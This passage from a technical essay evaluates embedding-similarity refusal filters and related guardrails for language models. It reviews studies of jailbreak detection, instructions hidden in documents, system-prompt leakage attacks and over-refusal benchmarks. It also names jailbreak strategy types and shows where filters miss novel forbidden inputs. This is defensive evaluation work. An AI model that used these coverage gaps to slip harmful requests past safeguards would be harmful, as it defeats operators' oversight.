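The proof is by counting. The 99 held-out scores and the new one make 100, all produced in the same way, so the new score is equally likely to have any rank. The filter misses the new draw only if its score is below the threshold, which is the fifth-lowest of the 99. The new score must then be among the five lowest of the 100, which has a probability of 5/100, or less if there are ties. In general, with n held-out exemplars and the threshold at the k-th lowest score, the chance of a miss is at most k/(n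 + 1). Statisticians call this argument conformal prediction, and it makes no assumption about the embedding model or the shape of the forbidden class.

The 5% miss rate is an average over repetitions of the whole procedure. A particular set of 99 exemplars may contain few difficult ones, which sets the threshold too high. In about one calibration in 20, the filter's true miss rate on the generator's output is above 9%. Using 999 held-out exemplars and the 50th-lowest score keeps the average at 5% and reduces this variation to about a third.

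The guarantee is valid only for draws from the same generator. Real forbidden inputs come from people, or from other software, and there is no reason for their scores to have the same distribution. Suppose 60% of them do resemble the generator's output and the filter misses 80% of the rest. The coverage gap is then

0.60 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.35

The filter lets through 35% of forbidden inputs, although the 5% guarantee still holds for the generator's examples. The 99 scores would be the same whether the filter missed none or all of the remaining inputs. Generating more held-out exemplars makes the 5% more precise but gives the operator no information about the 80%.

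### Near-duplicates make the threshold stricter

Calibration can also go wrong if the generator produces near-duplicates. A held-out exemplar with a near copy in the exemplar set scores very high. If many held-out exemplars have such copies, the fifth-lowest score rises and every cap shrinks. At a fixed threshold, near-duplicates do little harm because their caps overlap.

To see by how much, suppose that draws with a near copy in the set score at least 0.95, and that the scores of all other draws, the fresh ones, are spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.9. The operator sets the threshold to miss 5% of all draws. As long as near copies make up no more than 95% of the draws, every miss is a fresh draw. If d is the share of draws with a near copy, the filter misses 0.05/(1 − d) of the fresh ones:

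| Draws with a near copy | Threshold | Angle covered around each exemplar | Fresh draws missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.615 | 52° | 5% |
| 50% | 0.63 | 51° | 10% |
| 80% | 0.675 | 48° | 25% |
| 90% | 0.75 | 41° | 50% |
| 95% | 0.90 | 26° | 100% |

In every row, the filter misses 5% of the generator's output, as intended. But people rarely type near copies of generated sentences, so their forbidden requests probably score more like fresh draws. A repetitive generator can therefore pass the calibration test easily but produce a filter that covers a much smaller region.

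The operator can correct for this by calibrating only on held-out exemplars that have no near copy in the set. The guarantee then applies to fresh draws, and in this example the threshold returns to 0.615. At this lower threshold the filter will also refuse more permitted inputs, and the operator can't tell how many without testing some.

### Adding permitted examples

Even a few permitted examples help. In the earlier two-dimensional example, no threshold could refuse the forbidden input at 90° and pass the permitted one at −45°. Adding a permitted example at −60° and subtracting the similarity to it from each score lowers the permitted input's score from 0.71 to −0.26 and raises the forbidden input's score from 0.64 to 1.51. Any threshold between −0.26 and 1.51 then separates the two inputs.

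Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, tested a filter of this kind, which they call JDPI. They start with thousands of prompts labeled harmful or benign and fine-tune an embedding model so that prompts with the same label move together and prompts with different labels move apart. They then group each class into clusters, between 4 and 12 of them, and use the cluster centres as prototypes. For an input with embedding z, the filter finds the cosine distance d_h to the nearest harmful prototype and d_b to the nearest benign one, and computes

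p = exp(−d_h/T) / ( exp(−d_h/T) + exp(−d_b/T) )

It refuses the input if p reaches a threshold τ. Qiu and Li choose τ and the constant T on separate labeled data. Rearranged, the condition for refusal is

d_b − d_h ≥ T ln( τ/(1 − τ) )

The left side equals the highest similarity to a harmful prototype minus the highest similarity to a benign one, so the rule has the same form as the difference of similarities in the vLLM Semantic Router documentation. Because the rule uses only this difference, it classifies even an input far from every prototype by whichever one is slightly closer.

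Because they had labeled examples of both classes, Qiu and Li could measure both kinds of error:

| Test data | Harmful inputs missed | Benign inputs refused |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix (prompts) | 6.6% | 5.0% |
| WildJailbreak (attack-like prompts) | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| BeaverTailsQA (questions with answers) | 23.1% | 15.1% |
| TomGibbs (multi-turn attacks, scored as single prompts) | 9.9% | 11.0% |
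| Average of 12 transfers between datasets | 26.1% | 32.6% |

In the first four rows, the prototypes and the test inputs come from the same dataset. For the last row, Qiu and Li built the filter on one dataset and tested it on another without changing the settings, and the benefit of the permitted examples largely disappeared. Two of the 12 transfers are between datasets that share some prompts. Across the other ten, accuracy averages 68%, while always guessing the more common class would give between 52% and 63%. Some of these errors reflect a change in the task, because the datasets define harm differently. BeaverTailsQA, for example, labels an answer together with its question. But an operator whose live traffic differs from the labeled examples could face a similar drop.

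Much of the accuracy within a dataset comes from fine-tuning the embedding model. With the original embeddings, the same prototype rule classified about 79% of inputs correctly on WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, compared with 94% and 95% after fine-tuning. The commercial gateways described earlier use general-purpose embeddings, so adding a list of permitted examples to one would probably help less than the table suggests.

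Qiu and Li also tried to make the filter represent forbidden content in more detail by training the embedding model to separate the harmful clusters from one another. On WildGuardMix, this raised a standard measure of cluster separation from 0.22 to 0.89, but the filter became worse at distinguishing forbidden content from permitted content, with its AUC falling from 0.986 to 0.961.

The false-positive rate also depends on which permitted inputs the test contains. In one experiment, the filter checked TomGibbs conversations turn by turn and blocked a conversation if it flagged any turn. When given the whole history, it blocked none of the 168 entirely harmless conversations but 45% of the 160 that used harmful vocabulary for a harmless purpose.

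### A centroid against a support vector machine

A filter can also use permitted examples as its target class and refuse whatever lies too far from them, as allow lists in commercial gateways do. *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, by Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi, tests this on a Japanese system that answers questions about export controls. An expert wrote the 86 permitted questions because real enquiries are too sensitive to use. The centroid filter averages the embeddings of these questions and refuses any input whose cosine similarity to the average is below a threshold. The alternative is a two-class support vector machine, which learns a flat boundary between the 86 permitted questions and 86 off-topic or dangerous ones. The centroid filter also uses those 86 negative examples, but only to choose its threshold.

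The researchers then took other queries that the system should refuse and added between one and five random export-control terms to each. These are the shares refused in the larger of their two test sets, which has 336 queries:

| Embedding model | Centroid, 1 term | Centroid, 5 terms | Support vector machine, 1 term | Support vector machine, 5 terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-bert-base-ja-en | 78% | 20% | 89% | 57% |
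| bert-base-japanese | 71% | 58% | 96% | 64% |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 55% | 9% | 98% | 68% |
| bge-m3 | 71% | 29% | 97% | 70% |
| bge-multilingual-gemma2 | 99% | 100% | 98% | 51% |

Rzepka and colleagues conclude that the centroid is more robust because any added text pulls an input away from the tight centre of the permitted questions. That explanation fits only the embedding model in the last row. With the other four, the support vector machine refused more queries at every step, and the added terms evidently pulled the queries toward the centre. The choice of embedding model mattered at least as much as the choice of boundary.

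Even the last row is hard to interpret, because the test contains no permitted questions. All 86 went into building the filters, so the test can't measure how often the filters refuse permitted questions. A threshold strict enough to refuse nearly everything would also produce results close to 100%. Like calibration on forbidden exemplars, the test measures errors only on the forbidden class.

### Modelling only what is permitted

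Permitted text is much easier to collect than forbidden text, and a filter that learns only from permitted text doesn't need machine-generated attacks. In *Trust the Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) built such a filter, T3, on the assumption that harmful prompts differ from typical safe ones. For most tests, they used about 40,000 prompts from public instruction and conversation datasets, including Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant.

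T3 embeds each prompt with three models. For each model, it computes four numbers that describe where the prompt lies relative to its neighbours. These numbers use regions that shrink where examples are dense, as in Tax's nearest-neighbour description. A one-class support vector machine or a density model then learns which combinations of the 12 numbers are normal for safe prompts, and the filter flags prompts that deviate.

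The paper reports an error rate that it defines as the share of safe prompts refused when the filter catches 95% of harmful ones. The figures don't fit that definition. One test had 46 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones, and the reported rate was 4.35%. That is 2 out of 46, while no whole number out of 250 gives it. Rates in another test match fractions of its 600 harmful prompts and not of its 1,500 safe ones. The figures are therefore most likely the share of harmful prompts missed when the filter refuses 5% of safe ones, and the table below presents them that way. The results are for the version with the one-class support vector machine:

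| Harmful test data | AUC | Harmful inputs missed at 5% false refusals |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard, human-resources violations | 0.998 | 0.4% |
| OffensEval, offensive social-media posts | 0.994 | 2.0% |
| HASOC, hateful social-media posts | 0.963 | 18.6% |
| AdvBench, harmful instructions | 0.958 | 17.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.862 | 45.4% |
| HarmBench | 0.810 | 58.5% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.759 | 68.0% |
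| BeaverTails | 0.608 | 87.6% |
| XSTest | 0.580 | 87.6% |

In all of these tests, the harmful texts come from the named dataset and the safe ones from the general collections, so the two groups differ in subject and style as well as in harm. A detector could do well on OffensEval by distinguishing social-media posts from instructions, and on the human-resources data by recognising the subject. Neither test shows how T3 treats a harmless post or a harmless question about human resources, which might look just as unusual as the harmful ones.

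The order of the rows supports this suspicion. T3 did best on texts that look least like instructions to a chatbot and worst on several sets of plainly worded requests. AdvBench is an exception, perhaps because its prompts closely resemble one another. Two of T3's four measures compare a prompt with the other prompts in the test batch, so a batch of prompts could stand out just because they are similar. When Ganguly and colleagues removed those two measures in a separate experiment, the share of harmful inputs missed rose from at most 1.6% to between 21% and 35%. A filter that judges inputs one at a time may therefore not match the published results.

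A simple nearest-neighbour rule on the same safe data did much worse on direct requests. Its AUC was 0.42 on AdvBench and 0.22 on BeaverTails, both worse than guessing. The harmful prompts were usually closer to the stored safe examples than new safe prompts were. An allow list based only on similarity could have the same problem.

Ganguly and colleagues' test on WildGuardMix also gives credit for detecting style. They counted a prompt as harmful if it was labeled harmful or if it was written in the style of an attack, even when it was labeled harmless. T3's AUC of 0.888 on this test therefore comes partly from flagging harmless prompts.

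Tests of over-refusal better show how much T3 responds to harm itself, because they use harmless prompts that sound dangerous. XSTest pairs such prompts with dangerous ones in similar wording. Ganguly and colleagues used it as another set of attacks to compare with their general safe prompts. T3 did little better than chance with the support vector machine and had an AUC of 0.68 with the density model.

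In the OR-Bench test, the safe and harmful prompts come from the same benchmark, so a filter can rely less on source and style to tell them apart. T3 had an AUC of 0.934 and missed 25% of the harmful prompts at a 5% false refusal rate. This result is the best evidence that the method detects more than an unfamiliar source. Llama Guard 3, which was trained on both safe and harmful examples, missed 15% at the same false refusal rate, though its AUC was lower, at 0.891.

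For OR-Bench, however, Ganguly and colleagues trained T3 on 3,500 of the benchmark's own safe prompts. These are harmless requests that sound dangerous, so training on them probably made the filter more likely to treat similar requests as normal. An operator who wants the same result would have to collect such borderline requests for their own product. A version trained only on ordinary instructions might refuse many of them, but Ganguly and colleagues don't report testing that version on OR-Bench.

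## What happens to forbidden content unlike any example?

A similarity filter passes every input that is far from all its examples. This is usually correct, because most requests are permitted and resemble nothing on a deny list, but the filter also passes forbidden requests unlike any the generator produced. Computer-vision researchers met a similar problem when programs trained to recognise certain objects were given photographs of other objects.

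*Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues, 2013) formally defined the problem. In open-set recognition, test inputs may belong to classes absent from the training data, so a classifier must be able to label an input "unknown", which many ordinary classifiers can't do. A support vector machine trained to separate dogs from birds and frogs draws a flat boundary and labels everything on one side "dog". If a raccoon falls on that side, the classifier labels it a dog, however far it is from the dogs in the training data.

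### Open space risk

Scheirer and colleagues call the region far from all known data open space. There is little basis for any label there, and open space risk measures how much of a classifier's labeled region consists of it. Write f(x) = 1 where the classifier recognises the class of interest and f(x) = 0 elsewhere. If O is the open space and S is a large ball containing both O and the known examples of the class, then

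open space risk = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

The denominator is the size of the whole region the classifier assigns to the class, and the numerator is the size of the part that lies in open space.

The formula requires a definition of "far." In *Towards Open World Recognition*, Bendale and Boult (2015) draw a ball of fixed radius around each training example and treat everything outside the balls as open space. Embeddings of length 1 lie on a sphere, and each ball covers a cap of that sphere, so the space near the examples has the same shape as the region a similarity filter covers.

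In the earlier two-dimensional filter, with exemplars at 0° and 40°, lowering the threshold increases the open space risk. If anything within 26° of an exemplar counts as near, a threshold of 0.9 covers a 92° arc, all of it near an exemplar, so the risk is zero. A threshold of 0.6 covers 146°, of which about 54° is open space, so the risk is 0.37. The filter refuses the forbidden input at 90° and the permitted one at −45° only at the lower threshold, and both lie in the added open space.

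Open space risk is a share of the space and doesn't account for how many inputs fall in each part of it, so an operator can't convert it into a false-positive rate or a coverage gap. Scheirer and colleagues justify the lack of weighting on the grounds that, far from the data, there is no evidence to make one label more likely than another.

It is also easy to reduce the risk to zero by making the caps tiny. Bendale and Boult prove that a suitable threshold exists for any score that falls with distance from the examples in the way their theorem requires, but they warn that the classifier may then hardly generalise. A similarity filter with such a threshold might refuse only copies of its examples. Scheirer and colleagues therefore minimise the sum of the open space risk and a weighted measure of the errors on known data.

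### Openness

Scheirer and colleagues also proposed a number for how open a recognition problem is:

openness = 1 − √( 2 × training classes / (test classes + target classes) )

The target classes are the ones the system has to identify. Suppose a filter has exemplars for eight categories of forbidden content, has to recognise those eight, and is tested on twelve. Its openness is 1 − √(16/20), or about 0.11. With 100 test categories, it would be 0.62.

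The formula doesn't include the number of examples per category or how often each category occurs, so adding a thousand examples across the same eight categories would leave openness at 0.11. Openness can even be negative. With eight training classes, eight test classes and one target class, it is −0.33. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) mentions difficulties with the practical definition and uses a version based only on the training and test classes.

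Openness is useful for describing a benchmark because its designer knows how many classes it contains, but to calculate it for a refusal filter, an operator would have to count the kinds of forbidden content that nobody has thought of yet.

### A separate radius for each example

A plain similarity filter draws a region of the same size around every example. *The Extreme Value Machine* (Rudd, Jain and colleagues, 2015) instead sets the size of each region by its example's distance to examples of other classes.

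For a stored example xᵢ, the method finds the closest examples from other classes and halves the distances to them. These half-distances estimate where the boundary should run. The method then fits a Weibull distribution to them, a curve that extreme value theory predicts for the smallest values in a large sample. The fit yields a scale λᵢ and a shape κᵢ, and the probability that a new input x belongs with xᵢ is

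Ψᵢ(x) = exp( −( ‖x − xᵢ‖ / λᵢ )^κᵢ )

The method gives the input the class of the stored example with the highest probability, or labels it "unknown" if that probability is below a threshold δ. With λᵢ = 0.5 and κᵢ = 4, for example, an input at distance 0.3 has a probability of 0.88, one at 0.5 has 0.37, and one at 0.8 has 0.001. With δ = 0.1, the method classifies the first two inputs and labels the last "unknown".

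To apply this to a refusal filter, an operator would treat forbidden exemplars as one class and permitted examples as another. The cap around each forbidden exemplar would be small if permitted examples were close by and large if the surrounding region were empty. Large caps could catch more new forbidden content, but they would also cause false alarms if the region were empty only because the operator had collected too few permitted examples.

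Rudd and colleagues also remove an example as redundant if another of the same class already gives it a probability of at least 0.5. In their test on ImageNet, a large image collection, this left 25% to 29% of the examples. An operator with a repetitive generator could remove near-duplicates in the same way. Straight-line distance worked poorly on the image features in that test, so Rudd and colleagues switched to cosine similarity.

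The threshold δ is harder to set, because it should depend on inputs that nobody has seen. On ImageNet, Rudd and colleagues treated some known classes as unknown and chose the value that worked best. In another test, on images of letters, they set δ to half the test's openness. *Extreme Value Theory for Open Set Classification* (2018) describes this formula as heuristic, and using the formula requires knowing the number of unknown classes.

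Distance also fails to identify unknown inputs that lie close to a known class. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2016) introduced OpenMax, which rejects an image if a neural network's class scores for it differ too much from the average scores for the predicted class. On 80,000 images, of which 30,000 were artificial or from unknown categories, OpenMax correctly classified 3,450 more than a threshold on the network's confidence did. But Bendale and Boult expect it to have trouble with, for instance, an unfamiliar type of shark when the network was trained on other sharks.

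### Unknown inputs in a deny-list filter

Like these methods, a deny-list filter checks whether an input is close enough to a stored example. If none is close enough, an open-set classifier labels the input "unknown", while a deny-list filter passes it to the model as if it were permitted.

Keeping open space risk low stops a classifier from assigning objects unlike its training examples to a known class. In a deny-list filter, the small caps that keep this risk low also limit false alarms on permitted requests, but they leave new kinds of forbidden content uncovered. Scheirer and colleagues assume that examples of the class of interest are reasonably easy to gather, while everything outside it varies without limit. For a deny list, the class of interest is forbidden content, and its unseen members are the inputs the operator worries about.

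Adding permitted examples doesn't automatically let the filter answer "unknown". Bendale and Boult (2015) warn against turning distances into probabilities that must add up to 1, because the nearest class can then get a probability near 1 even if the input is far from every class. Qiu and Li's prototype filter uses such probabilities, so it would need a separate distance limit to detect inputs that resemble neither the permitted nor the forbidden examples.

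### Pass, refuse or check

Once a filter can detect distant inputs, meaning those far from both the forbidden examples and a set of permitted examples, the operator has to decide how to handle them. The definition includes permitted examples because refusing everything far from the forbidden ones would block nearly all permitted requests.

Suppose 10,000 inputs arrive, of which 100 are forbidden. The filter refuses 60 of these because they are close to an exemplar. Another 30 are distant from both sets, and the last 10 resemble permitted examples. Among the 9,900 permitted inputs, 5%, or 495, are also distant from both sets. A slower check, such as a language model that reads the request, catches 80% of the forbidden inputs it receives and wrongly refuses 5% of the permitted ones. Leaving aside permitted inputs close to the deny list, the results are:

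| Policy for distant inputs | Forbidden inputs let through | Permitted inputs refused | Inputs checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse | 10 | 495 | 0 |
| Slower check | 16 | about 25 | 525 |

Refusing stops 30 more forbidden inputs than passing does, but it also blocks 495 permitted ones. The slower check catches nearly as many forbidden inputs with far fewer mistakes, and it reads only about 5% of the traffic. None of the policies affects the 10 forbidden inputs that look like permitted ones. The nearest-neighbour rule's poor results in the T3 tests suggest that there may be many such inputs in practice.

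How much a slower check helps depends on which inputs it misses. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested several detectors on about 105,000 prompts. Llama Guard flagged 97.4% of plain harmful requests, but only 28.9% of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its rules, and 27.4% of malicious instructions hidden in emails, documents or other data. Its false-positive rate was 3.0%. Fomin also tested a general language model as a judge. It caught between 11% and 93% of the hidden instructions, depending on how its prompt was worded. Its false-positive rate was 1.4% with the wording that caught the fewest and 18.9% with the wording that caught the most. If most of the inputs that reach the check are of a type it handles badly, the 80% in the example is much too high.

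A check can also produce new exemplars. Bendale and Boult propose having people label the unknown inputs and adding a new class once there are enough of them. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models, with a guardrail that looks for prompts unlike ordinary language and learns from examples of new attacks. Its developers held back 50 prompts of each attack type for testing and used the rest for updates. They then retested it on 954 familiar prompts, because training on new attacks can make a classifier worse at recognizing old ones. A similarity filter doesn't have this problem, since adding an exemplar never lowers a score.

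### Refusing whatever is off-topic

Chua and colleagues at Singapore's Government Technology Agency chose to refuse unfamiliar requests. Their off-topic guardrail compares each user request with the system prompt, in which the developer defines the application's purpose, and refuses requests outside that purpose. The agency began using it in September 2024. The guardrail returns a score between 0 and 1, and thresholds at the agency are typically between 0.4 and 0.6.

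This approach needs no list of forbidden subjects. Chua and colleagues took harmful prompts from three outside collections, paired each with a randomly chosen system prompt, and counted how many the guardrail refused. They tested two versions. One embeds the system prompt and the request separately, and the other reads them together:

| Collection | Separate embeddings | Read together |
|---|---|---|
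| HarmBench | 99% | 83% |
| TrustLLM | 97% | 78% |
| Localised harmful prompts | 86% | 74% |

Chua and colleagues suggest running a fast embedding model on every request and sending uncertain cases to a second model that reads both texts together. But in this test, the second model caught fewer harmful prompts than the embedding model in all three collections.

The random pairing makes the task easier because a harmful prompt has little to do with most narrow applications, so the guardrail can refuse it as irrelevant. The test is weak evidence of how the guardrail handles forbidden requests that are on topic, such as asking a hospital's chatbot for another patient's records.

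The guardrail also seems to respond to more than relevance. Chua and colleagues tested it on JailbreakBench, which contains both benign and harmful prompts. If they paired the benign prompts with random system prompts too, most of those should also have been off-topic, and a detector of relevance alone would have had an AUC near 0.5. The version with separate embeddings scored 0.92, so it may have picked up features of harmful or attack-like text.

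The policy suits a narrow application because the developer can describe nearly everything users should ask. A tax office's chatbot, for example, can rightly refuse to write a poem. A general assistant receives permitted requests about almost any subject, in many styles and languages, and a new kind of request is usually harmless. In the example above, if 30% of permitted requests were unlike any stored example, refusing distant inputs would block 2,970 of them to stop the same 30 forbidden ones. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that "off-topic" has little meaning for an application with instructions such as "Chat about anything".

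### Withholding one type at a time

Operators can't test a filter on forbidden content that nobody has imagined, but they can treat a known type as new. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, did this with a trained classifier. They combined two public collections containing 1,483 jailbreak prompts and 13,735 ordinary ones. They labeled a small part of the jailbreaks by strategy, then trained classifiers on those labels to sort the rest.

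The researchers chose five types that they judged numerous enough to test. For each one, they removed every prompt with that label from the training data, trained a detector on the other types and on ordinary prompts, and tested it on the type they had removed. The detector was a fine-tuned version of BERT, a small language model. The AUC was at least 0.99 each time, but the share of missed jailbreaks varied:

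| Withheld type | Examples in the labeled set | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Character role play | 112 | 4% |
| Superior model | 38 | 0% |
| Simulated jailbreaking | 34 | 4% |
| Sudo mode | 22 | 0% |
| Ethical appeal | 10 | 8% |

When the training data included all types, the detector missed 1.7% on average. Hawkins and colleagues attribute the differences to what remained in the training data. The three types in the middle of the table belong to one family, so when one was withheld, the detector still learned from the other two. Ethical appeal is the least similar to the rest, and the detector missed more prompts of that type than of any other. Withholding character role play removed the most training examples.

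The miss rate for truly new jailbreaks is probably higher than these figures. The classifiers that assigned the types were only somewhat over 80% accurate, so some prompts of the withheld type may have stayed in the training data under another label. The prompts also share vocabulary, such as references to OpenAI and to ethics, which could make a jailbreak detectable whatever its strategy. With so few labeled examples of ethical appeal, the gap between 4% and 8% is weak evidence by itself.

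Fomin found a much larger drop for one category. His detector is a linear classifier that reads a language model's internal activity. He first withheld one dataset at a time, then all datasets in a category. These are the shares of prompts that the detector classified correctly:

| Category tested | One dataset withheld | Whole category withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
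| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Instructions hidden in other data | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Benign prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

The plain harmful requests category consists of two datasets that produce similar internal activity in the model. When only one was withheld, the detector could still learn from the other. For jailbreaks and hidden instructions, removing the related datasets barely changed accuracy, but accuracy was already low, so the detector had apparently learned little about any of these datasets from the others. A small drop in accuracy is therefore reassuring only if the filter also catches most of the withheld type.

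Other defences worked almost as well on unfamiliar attacks as on familiar ones. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a method that adjusts parts of the protected model. It rejected an average of 96.4% of attacks after training only on plain harmful requests, and 96.6% after training on three families of attack. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), a detector caught 99.98% of attacks from families withheld from training one at a time, with no false alarms. All four families try to make a chatbot reveal its developer's instructions. When a withheld family differs only in its method of asking, the training data may still include examples with the same goal and much of the same wording, which may not be true for forbidden content on a new subject.

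All of these detectors learned from permitted examples or adjusted the protected model, so their results don't directly apply to a filter that only measures distance. Fomin's comparison suggests such a filter would do worse. He tested a rule that classifies a prompt by its distance from the average malicious prompt and the average benign one. With one dataset withheld at a time, this rule classified 76.0% of prompts correctly, compared with 81.8% for the linear classifier. On two collections of hidden instructions, the differences were 31 and 37 percentage points.

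An operator can run the test on a similarity filter without training anything, by removing all exemplars of one category, leaving the threshold unchanged and measuring recall on test inputs from that category. In the two-dimensional example, let the exemplar at 40° stand for a category that includes the forbidden inputs at 30° and 60°. At a threshold of 0.9, the filter catches both. Without that exemplar, their scores drop to 0.87 and 0.50, and the filter misses both. If the filter had another exemplar at 10°, from a neighbouring category, the input at 30° would score 0.94 and the filter would still refuse it.

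The result thus depends on how the operator divides forbidden content into categories. Withholding a narrow category leaves similar content in the exemplar set, so recall is high, while broad categories make the test harder. The operator can also only withhold categories already on the list. An unlisted category may be further from the remaining exemplars than any of these, and recall on it could be lower than the worst result in the test.

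## Why do language models leave parts of a category ungenerated?

When a language model generates the exemplar set, it can leave out parts of a category without anyone intending it. The operator may then not know what is missing, as they would after withholding a category for a test. If an operator asks a model for an example of fraud a thousand times, it will probably repeat the familiar schemes, occasionally produce a few unusual ones, and never produce some real ones. There are several causes, but few researchers have measured them on forbidden content, so much of the evidence comes from studies of metaphors, poems and newsgroup posts.

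### Typical answers crowd out rare ones

A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability and drawing one at random. If the operator repeats an instruction, the model draws from the same probabilities, so the most likely answers keep recurring. Common settings also exclude unlikely tokens. When top-p is set to 0.9, for example, the software keeps only the most probable tokens that together account for 90% of the probability at each step. A rare example can't appear if it depends on a token that the software always discards.

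Models repeat themselves even when the task calls for variety. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) describes a test in which six models had to name unrelated words. On average, a model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5% of its output. Nineteen words were among the 30 most frequent for at least three of the six models, so an operator who combines several generators may get much of the same content from each.

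In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues put open-ended questions to more than 70 models and compared pairs of answers to the same question. Even with a sampling method designed to increase variety, 81% of the pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.7, and 61% were above 0.8. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that such figures overstate the repetition. Answers to the same question that express different ideas still had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, because they share a subject, a rough length and a tone. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs were above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real. But neither team has a baseline for how similar people's answers would be.

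Schaeffer and colleagues also had 15 models write 750 metaphors about time. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, while 23 other comparisons appeared fewer than seven times each. Of the 37 comparisons, 26 occurred only in answers that listed several metaphors. Answers about time were among the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried, so answers on other subjects may be more evenly spread. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) reports a similar pattern in about 1.1 million poems from 16 models, which rely heavily on stock words and rhymes but also include a long tail of varied work. Models can often produce rare content, but an operator may need to sample a great many times to get it.

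A model that repeats ideas doesn't necessarily leave a gap in coverage. Schaeffer and colleagues used the embedding model text-embedding-3-small, for which API7 chose a threshold of 0.47. At that threshold, a stored metaphor comparing time to a river would match most metaphors that compare time to something else. But those metaphors all answer the same prompt, whereas people phrase requests in many ways, and API7's filter missed most of the probes that used unrelated words.

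### Instruction tuning and human preferences

Developers turn a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant in stages. Instruction tuning trains it on sample requests and answers. Preference training then makes it more likely to give the kinds of answers people rated higher and less likely to give others. Researchers widely attribute repetitive output to this process. Preference training itself may contribute little to the repetition, although it seems an obvious cause.

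In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions after every stage of training for four models. The answers were already very similar after instruction tuning, with an average similarity above 0.7 for most questions. Preference training and a final round of reinforcement learning raised the average only modestly. Schaeffer and colleagues' results imply that part of this similarity comes from answering the same question, but that applies equally to every stage.

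Fortier and colleagues then fine-tuned a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors about other subjects. The model still used some comparisons more often than others, such as a river for time. Adding one training example with the most common comparison brought its share to between 48% and 92%, depending on the subject. Adding one that compared the subject to food had no such effect. For time, the model learned a food comparison only after training on five to seven copies.

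Without fine-tuning, the base model produced varied metaphors from a plain prompt, but it compared time to a river in 87% of cases when the prompt began like an assistant's reply. Fortier and colleagues conclude that models probably acquire the metaphors they repeat most from the original training text, and that instruction tuning makes these metaphors appear more often. Their experiments cover metaphors on five subjects and a small fine-tuning set, so the findings may not apply to forbidden content.

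### Topics that a base model reaches

In *BARE*, Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a category the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B cover. They gave each model three examples from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages from 20 online discussion groups, and had it write 500 posts, choosing the group for each one. The base model covered every group except talk.religion.misc. The instruction-tuned model covered 14 groups according to the paper's text, but 12 (60%) according to the chart's caption.

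Chance can't explain six or eight missing groups. If the instruction-tuned model had sampled the groups evenly, each would have received about 25 of the 500 posts, or 5%. When a group has none, its true share is below 0.6% at 95% confidence.

Zhu and colleagues' remedy has two stages. The base model first writes drafts from a few examples. An instruction-tuned model then revises each draft separately, correcting errors and making it more realistic while keeping its subject. To test the result, the researchers trained a classifier on 500 posts from each method and had it sort 500 real posts into the 20 groups. These are the shares it sorted correctly:

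| Source of the training posts | Models with 8 billion parameters | Models with 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model | 26% | 30% |
| Base model | 41% | 29% |
| Base model, then revision | 40% | 49% |

The classifier needed both stages to do well with the larger models, but revision did not improve on the base model's results with the smaller ones.

The variety has to come from the first stage. When Zhu and colleagues used an instruction-tuned model for both stages to write school maths problems, the average similarity between problems was 0.42. Using a base model in the first stage lowered it to 0.31, and a model trained on the resulting problems answered 29.8% of test questions correctly instead of 25.4%. Revision can also reduce variety. GPT-4o's revisions raised the average similarity of the larger base model's newsgroup posts from 0.16 to 0.29, which was higher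 than the instruction-tuned model's 0.25.

Zhu and colleagues tested only harmless content. With forbidden content, every draft would go in the second stage to a model that may have been trained to refuse such material, which could then reject or tone down the drafts that the base model contributed.

### What the instructions ask for

A generator can vary only what its instructions leave open. For *The Safety Operator* (2026), researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write 200 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to extend an existing benchmark. They set quotas for each category and required every prompt to be 12 to 14 words long and to use a direct command such as "Create a script...". These limits help keep test prompts comparable, but in an exemplar set they would exclude long messages and indirect requests, however many prompts the operator generated. CoPro's instructions similarly excluded captions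 without the forbidden word. Quotas stop one category from crowding out another, but a harm that fits none of the listed categories gets no prompts.

Seed examples also make a model's output more like themselves. When Fortier and colleagues put nature-themed metaphors in a base model's prompt, its own comparisons shifted toward images such as mist, seeds and fog. When Zhu and colleagues' base model generated coding questions, it copied phrases from its three examples, and its questions were more alike than the instruction-tuned model's, with an average similarity of 0.47 against 0.39. An operator who seeds a generator with three remembered incidents may therefore get many variations on those three.

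Asking for originality has a limited effect. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their metaphor prompt, all of which spread the embeddings further apart. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a language model could classify. The effective number of ideas, which gives less weight to rare ones, rose from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could be due to chance. An operator who looks only at the embeddings could mistake new wording for new subject matter.

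### Refusals and softened text

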